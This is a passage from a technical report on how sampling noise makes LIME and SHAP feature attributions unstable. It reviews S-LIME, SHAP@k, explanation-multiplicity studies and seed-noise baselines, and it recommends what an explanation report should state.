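S-LIME adds perturbations until LASSO's choices are likely to repeat. At each step, it compares the two features that correlate most strongly with the unexplained output. Let ĉ₁ and ĉ₂ be the sizes of these correlations and s² the estimated variance of the difference for a single point. In a new run with n points, the difference would be approximately normal with mean ĉ₁ − ĉ₂ and variance 2s²/n. The factor of 2 is there because the old and the new run both contain sampling error. S-LIME accepts the leading feature if

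$$\hat c_1-\hat c_2 > Z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{2s^2}{n}},$$

where Z_α is 1.645 for a 5% chance that the order reverses. Otherwise it increases the sample to

$$n' = n\left(\frac{Z_\alpha}{Z_p}\right)^2, \qquad Z_p=\frac{\hat c_1-\hat c_2}{\sqrt{2s^2/n}},$$

and starts again. If 1,000 points give Z_p = 0.8, the next attempt uses about 4,200. Two equally important features would keep this going forever, so the user sets a maximum.

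Zhou and colleagues took 50 cases from each of two medical data sets and explained each case 20 times. LIME used 1,000 perturbations. S-LIME could use up to 10,000 for a random forest with 30 features and up to 100,000 for a recurrent network that predicts sepsis from 600 features. The table gives the average Jaccard index between runs.

| Top features compared | Breast cancer, LIME | Breast cancer, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
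|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

In the sepsis results, S-LIME's stability depended on the goal. Its runs almost always agreed on the top five features but agreed less well on the top three. S-LIME was allowed 10 or 100 times as many perturbations, so the comparison doesn't show that it uses them more efficiently. Its advantage is that it determines automatically when to use the extra ones.

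The 5% error rate is also approximate. S-LIME tests only the top two candidates, although a third may be almost as close. It also repeats the test after each increase in sample size, which gives it several chances to accept a wrong order.

### SHAP@k

Lenders in the United States must tell rejected applicants the main reasons for the decision, which requires a correct short list of features rather than accurate values for all of them. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) presents a stopping rule for this case. Its "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every feature on the list has a Shapley value no more than ε below the true k-th largest.

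The simple way to get this guarantee is to sample until every feature's confidence interval is at most ε wide. SHAP@k instead checks only the boundary between the k leading features and the rest. It stops when the highest upper limit among the other features exceeds the lowest lower limit among the k leading features by no more than ε. A feature far above the boundary can therefore keep a wide interval. If two features at the boundary are nearly tied, the rule still stops eventually, since either one is acceptable in the top k.

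Kariyappa and colleagues tested the rule on neural networks for four credit data sets, with k = 4, ε = 0.005 and δ = 10⁻⁶. The table shows the average number of evaluations that KernelSHAP needed under each rule.

| Data set | Features | Possible masks | Every interval narrow | SHAP@k rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 61 | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ | 221,114 | 27,632 |
| Home equity loans | 23 | 8.4 million | 59,230 | 12,986 |
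| UCI credit approval | 15 | 32,768 | 34,336 | 7,275 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 2,048 | 6,883 | 5,593 |

The new rule reduced the number of evaluations by a factor of 1.2 to 8. For the data set with 11 features, however, both rules needed more evaluations than the 2,048 possible masks. Missing features took their values from a single reference applicant, so each mask had one fixed output, and evaluating every mask once would have given the exact answer.

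Kariyappa and colleagues also applied the rule to a sampler that estimates each feature separately and can therefore concentrate on the two features at the boundary. This sampler needed fewer evaluations than KernelSHAP on two of the data sets, about the same number on German credit, and twice as many on UCI credit approval. KernelSHAP can't concentrate its sampling this way, because every mask contributes to all the coefficients.

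Many of the evaluations are needed only because δ is so small. With 61 features, it requires intervals of about 5.6 standard errors on each side. Allowing a 5% chance of failure would reduce this to about 3.3 and cut the number of evaluations by nearly two thirds. The guarantee is also less firm than δ = 10⁻⁶ suggests, because it relies on a normal approximation far out in the tails. It doesn't cover the order of features within the list. To find the order, Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running the method for a list of one, then two, and so on up to k, but they haven't tested this.

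### Library defaults

The SHAP library's automatic setting for KernelSHAP is 2d + 2,048 evaluations. LIME's defaults are 1,000 for images and 5,000 for text and tabular data, however many units there are.

With up to 11 units, SHAP's default number of evaluations is enough to measure every mask, so the Shapley values are exact for the given background data. In the example with 30 units, the default of 2,108 evaluations would reduce the largest standard error to about 2% of the spread. Reaching 1% took 8,000 independent masks, but SHAP pairs its masks. With the gains from pairing that Covert and Lee measured, the requirement would fall to between 600 and 3,200, so the default is reasonable for accurate values on tabular data like theirs. It is far below what SHAP@k needed on the three larger credit data sets, although those tests required an extremely low failure rate.

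LIME's 5,000 perturbations would reduce the error rate for the coefficients of 0.75 and 0.7 from about 20% to 2.5%. That is probably too few for the sepsis model, where S-LIME could use up to 100,000.

A fixed default can't suit every model, because the number of masks needed depends on the residual and on the gaps between attributions, which the user learns only from the first few hundred masks. *shapr* can instead sample in batches, estimating the standard errors by bootstrap as it goes and stopping when they meet a convergence criterion.

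## What sampling noise implies for trust in an explanation

Suppose a lender uses SHAP to tell a rejected applicant why the model turned her down. The argument against relying on a single run has three steps:

1. The lender uses the explanation to name the reasons for one decision.
2. A second run of the same method, on the same model and the same applicant, gives other reasons.
3. So a single run doesn't establish what the reasons were.

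The first step fits a lender that has to give its main reasons, but not every user. An engineer looking for bugs may only want to notice a large attribution where there should be none, and can then check for a bug in other ways. The second step is an empirical claim, and how far it holds depends on the data, the model and what changes between runs.

### Explanation multiplicity in SHAP

In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) use the term explanation multiplicity for cases where repeated runs of the same method explain the same prediction in substantially different ways. Their opening example is a loan applicant whom a model rated a bad risk with a probability of 0.94. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. The table shows the results of five runs.

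| Feature | Lowest and highest attribution | Best and worst rank | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1 to 4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1 to 5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1 to 6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3 to 11 | 3 |
| Loan duration | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2 to 5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2 to 11 | 1 |

This applicant is far from typical. For the median applicant in the same data, three features made the top three in at least four of the five runs.

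The main experiments cover four tabular data sets and five kinds of model: decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, a plain neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data). Hwang and colleagues explained each prediction five times, drawing 100 new background rows each time, which gives ten pairs of runs per prediction. The next table shows how often two KernelSHAP runs disagreed about FT-Transformer's predictions when the background rows were drawn at random.

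| Data set | Features | Predictions explained | Different top three | Different leading feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 16 | 198 | 28% | 4% |
| Diabetes | 8 | 79 | 30% | 6% |
| ACS Income | 8 | 9,192 | 24% | not reported |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | 9,000 | 49% | 43% |

A confident prediction didn't guarantee a stable explanation. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, feature rankings sometimes varied more for confident predictions than for uncertain ones.

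Hwang and colleagues judge whether such differences are large by comparing them with two random baselines. For magnitudes, they generate pairs of explanations that randomly divide a total attribution of 0.4 among the features, and use the typical distance between the two. For rankings, they generate pairs of random variations on a common ranking. They set each threshold at the lowest value over a range of settings.

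The share of pairs above the threshold rounds to 0% everywhere when measured by distance, but is 24% to 49% when measured by the top three features, as the table shows. Hwang and colleagues conclude that distances can hide instability, which is true, but the two thresholds also differ greatly in strictness. For Give Me Some Credit, the distance threshold is about 0.125. (This is the report author's own calculation, as are the others in this section that name no source.) Runs were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from an explanation based on all the training rows. Replacing just one feature exceeds the top-three threshold, so the 24% to 49% is how often the top three changed at all.

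Choosing background rows more carefully didn't make rankings stable. CTE ("compress then explain") picks 100 rows whose distribution closely matches that of the whole training set. It can reduce differences in magnitude, but rankings remained about as unstable as with random rows. The share of pairs with different leading features fell from 43% to 32% on Give Me Some Credit, but rose slightly on German credit and diabetes. PredStrat, which draws equally from five bands of predicted probability, didn't solve the problem either. With these three methods, the top three features on Give Me Some Credit changed in 10% to 65% of pairs, depending on the model.

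### Noise from background rows and noise from masks

Three of the four data sets have at most ten features, and KernelSHAP's budget of up to 1,024 masks was enough to evaluate every possible mask. All the disagreement on these data sets therefore comes from the background rows, and drawing more masks couldn't have reduced it.

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, also explained predictions on a diabetes data set. They ran SHAP 50 times per prediction and got practically identical attributions each time, probably because they kept the same background rows, while Hwang and colleagues drew new ones. Two studies of similar data can reach opposite conclusions about whether SHAP is stable and both be correct.

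The German credit dataset has 65,536 possible masks, so KernelSHAP had to sample them. When Hwang and colleagues used all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features still changed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the two neural networks. Because the background rows were fixed, the remaining variation presumably came from sampling the masks.

Mask sampling probably matters more on a heart-arrhythmia data set with 278 features, where 1,024 masks amount to fewer than four per feature. The software kept only ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared about five of them. In 34% to 38% of pairs, the two runs had different leading features. The background rows also changed between runs, so the experiment can't separate their effect from that of mask sampling.

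### Variation between retrained models

Hwang and colleagues also held the explainer's settings fixed and retrained the model with different seeds. On the two small data sets, German credit and diabetes, retraining generally changed the explanations more than new background rows did, though not for every model. New background rows had the larger effect on the two large data sets. A small training set leaves more room for equally accurate models that rely on different features.

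Correlated features make this worse, because a model can use one in place of another. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports results for 50 models trained on the same data with different seeds. The order of 23% of feature pairs was unstable when all models were explained on the same test set. This rose to 37% when the test set changed too, so a study that changes both the seed and the test set can overstate how much the models differ.

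More masks can't remove these differences between models, because each model has its own target coefficients. The differences are irrelevant if an applicant asks why this model rejected her, but they matter a lot if she asks what to change before applying again and the lender retrains every month.

The terminology is confusing. *Rashomon Sets and Model Multiplicity in Federated Learning* (2026) discusses "explanation multiplicity" as a kind of disagreement among equally good models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses "decision-basis multiplicity" for cases where such models reach the same decision on apparently different grounds, and warns that different attributions don't prove that the models work differently inside.

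### What one run can establish

The third step of the argument is too strong, because a single run with error bars can establish some reasons. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, test the top-ranked feature against every feature below it, using only the estimates and their variances. If it passes, they test the second feature against those below it, and so on until a test fails.

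When the runner-up is the closest competitor, the test requires

$$\frac{\hat\beta_1-\hat\beta_2}{\sqrt{\operatorname{SE}_1^2+\operatorname{SE}_2^2}} > 1.96$$

for a 5% error rate. In the earlier example with 30 units and 500 masks, the three largest attributions were 0.42, 0.30 and 0.28, with standard errors of at most 0.02. The first is at least 4.2 standard errors ahead of the second, so one run establishes the leading unit. The order of the next two remains open if their standard errors are near 0.02, since the gap is then only 0.7 standard errors.

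Goldwasser and Hooker checked the method on 30 inputs from each of five data sets, with 50 runs per input, and the error rate never exceeded the chosen level. But for a neural network trained on the German credit data, the test couldn't confirm even SHAP's leading feature for more than a quarter of the inputs.

Error bars also have to include the noise from the choice of background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, KernelSHAP evaluated every mask, so an error bar that reflects only the choice of masks would be zero. Yet two runs ranked different features first 43% of the time. Because Shapley values are linear in v, the explanation here is the average of 100 explanations, one for each background row. Each feature's standard error is therefore the standard deviation of its 100 values divided by √100. Software that saves the output for each mask and row can compute this without running the model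 again.

### What more computation fixes

Sampling noise shrinks as the sample grows. On Give Me Some Credit, using 1,600 random background rows instead of 100 reduced the share of pairs with a different top three from 49% to 19%. On the diabetes data, using all 313 training rows reduced that share to zero.

Using every training row would remove the sampling noise entirely, and this is often practical for a single disputed decision. Hwang and colleagues needed about 24 hours on one graphics processor to explain 9,000 predictions with 100 rows, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, using all 36,000 training rows would take about an hour for one applicant and about a year for all 9,000.

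More computation doesn't remove differences that come from estimating different value functions. Hwang and colleagues also tried using 100 K-Means cluster centres as the background, which defines a different value function. Repeated runs agreed closely, and K-Means would have looked like the best method on repeatability alone. But for a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top three features differed from those based on all the training rows in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random rows and 16% for CTE.

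### Near-equal attributions and averages

Many changes in rank involve features with nearly equal attributions. If two features swap order between two explanations, the gap between their attributions in either explanation is at most √2 times the distance between the explanations. On Give Me Some Credit, the average distance between explanations from random rows and those from all rows was at most 0.010. Features that swap order therefore typically differ by no more than about 1.4 percentage points of predicted probability.

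Even 1.4 points may matter, because only 6.7% of borrowers in these data default. Swaps of this kind mostly undermine the claim that a feature was *the main* reason, and much less the claim that it was *a* reason. But near-ties don't explain all the differences between runs. In the opening example, the attribution of existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084, so it would have counted as a major reason in one run and not at all in another.

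One remedy for near-ties is to end the list at a clear gap. Conti and colleagues tested this with LIME on a customer-churn data set. The top six features were clearly separate from the rest for about 60% of the customers, and the top four for about 30%.

Attributions averaged over many predictions can be reliable even when single explanations aren't. If each attribution has a standard error of 0.02 and the errors are independent, the average over 1,000 predictions has a standard error of about 0.0006. If all the explanations use the same 100 background rows, the errors aren't independent, and much of the noise remains after averaging.

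Many global importance scores average absolute values, so sampling noise biases them upward. A feature with no effect and a standard error of 0.02 would get an average absolute attribution of about 0.016, however many predictions the user includes. More masks or background rows per prediction would reduce this bias. Even a very accurate average doesn't explain why the model rejected a particular applicant.

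### Measuring seed noise first

Researchers often report that changing the data or the model alters the explanations. Such a result means little unless they compare the difference with the one that comes from changing only the seed. Patel (2026) builds an experiment around this comparison in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*.

Patel trained a random forest on census income data and left it unchanged throughout. Before passing a person's data to the forest, he replaced their exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. The bands were either equally wide or held roughly equal numbers of people. He explained predictions for the same 120 people under every condition, using 1,500 masks for KernelSHAP and 5,000 perturbations for LIME.

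To measure seed noise, he also compared repeated explanations based on the exact ages. The table gives the median change in age's attribution as a multiple of this noise.

| Age bands | KernelSHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 59 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 9.1 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 3.4 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 17 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 9.9 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 2.4 | 0.10 |

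Four of the six LIME results are no larger than the difference between two ordinary runs. Without that baseline, all 12 results would have looked like effects of the age bands.

The age bands may have had an effect even if the ratio is below 1. Patel used the same seed for the exact and the banded ages, which cancels much of the noise, but the baseline compares different seeds. Sharing seeds is the better test of whether an effect exists, while the baseline shows whether somebody comparing two separate runs could notice it.

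The baseline should also include every source of randomness in a new run. KernelSHAP's seed noise was only about 0.0003 in predicted probability, which is implausibly low if each run drew 40 new background rows, so Patel probably used the same 40 rows throughout. If so, the KernelSHAP ratios would be smaller for a lender whose software draws new rows each time.

The age bands changed the size of the attributions but hardly affected the rankings, and the top three features usually stayed the same. Hwang and colleagues instead found small changes in size and large changes in rank. A study that reports only one measure can therefore miss the instability.

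Patel cautions that banding changes the age that the forest receives, so part of the change in the explanation may be a correct response to a different input. The results also come from one data set, one feature and one model.

### Repeatable but misleading explanations

An explanation can be perfectly repeatable and still describe the model badly, as can happen with deterministic variants of LIME. Conti and colleagues acknowledge that a method can get the top score on their stability measure even if its attributions are unrelated to the model.

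Interactions and curvature are one reason a linear explanation can fit a model poorly even with many samples. Patel's LIME fits used 5,000 perturbations for 12 features, and two runs usually ranked the features almost identically, with a median correlation of 0.94. Yet the median fit explained only about 55% of the weighted variance in the forest's output. With so many points per coefficient, adding more would hardly change that figure.

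Masked inputs can also be unrealistic. Replacing features independently can produce a 17-year-old with a doctorate, and the training data doesn't determine how a model should treat such a person. A dishonest lender could exploit this. Suppose its model uses ten features and rejects an applicant because of her race, but only if the application looks real. If the application looks artificial, the model approves it exactly when it contains her high income. Suppose also that every masked version of her application looks artificial.

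The exact Shapley values are then 0.9 for income and −0.1 for each of the other nine features, so race looks no more important than the others. An equal-weight fit gives race a coefficient of about −0.002. With enough masks, every run would give these answers with very narrow error bars. The equal-weight fit would also explain more than 99% of the variance on fresh masks and so pass that test, because fresh masks are artificial too. Patel cites an attack of this kind by Slack and colleagues, who hid a biased model from both LIME and SHAP.

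### Stability and robustness to small input changes

In this report, stability means agreement between runs that differ only in their random seed. Telnoff and colleagues call this consistency. Other authors use "stability" to mean that similar inputs get similar explanations. Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2025) call that property robustness in *Beyond single-model XAI*. They measure it by changing an input slightly, keeping only the versions with the same predicted class, and averaging the rank correlations between the original explanation and the new ones.

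TreeSHAP has no sampling noise, but its exact attributions may still change sharply when a small change in income crosses a threshold in the tree. This jump may correctly describe a model that behaves differently on the two sides of the threshold. More masks wouldn't remove the jump, and an explanation that hid it would be less faithful.

When an attribution method uses random sampling, a robustness test also picks up seed noise. If two LIME explanations of the same input, run with different seeds, have a rank correlation of only 0.8, explanations of two slightly different inputs with different seeds will usually do no better, even if the model treats both inputs identically. Anyone who finds a correlation of 0.75 between neighbouring inputs needs the 0.8 as a baseline. Without it, they would mistake most of the noise for a lack of robustness and could easily miss the natural remedy of using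 more masks.

### What to report with an explanation

Readers should expect a report to give the budget: the number of units, the number of masks and whether they were paired, and the number of background rows or retrainings behind each measurement. "We used SHAP with 1,000 samples" leaves out the background rows, which caused most of the disagreement in the study by Hwang and colleagues. The report should also say what replaces a missing unit, because that determines the target.

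An explanation should also report its random seed, ideally one chosen before the first run so that a lender can't rerun the method until it produces a convenient list of reasons. A seed doesn't always make the result reproducible. Hwang and colleagues found that the seed they set had no effect on how the software sampled KernelSHAP's masks. Saving the masks and the measured outputs is safer and lets others refit the regression and compute their own error bars.

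Every attribution needs an error bar and a note of which sources of noise it covers. Hwang and colleagues suggest doing several runs instead and reporting each feature's median attribution, range of ranks and how often it reached the top three, much like the table for the loan applicant. Five runs are enough to reveal serious instability, but they give only a rough estimate of its size.

Finally, the report should state how well the linear model predicts the output on masks not used to fit it. If it predicts poorly, adding up its coefficients is not a reliable way to predict the effect of removing several units. A good score applies only to masked inputs, so important decisions also call for tests on realistic ones. In the dishonest lender example, changing only the recorded race on a complete application would reveal the rule that thousands of masked inputs had not.
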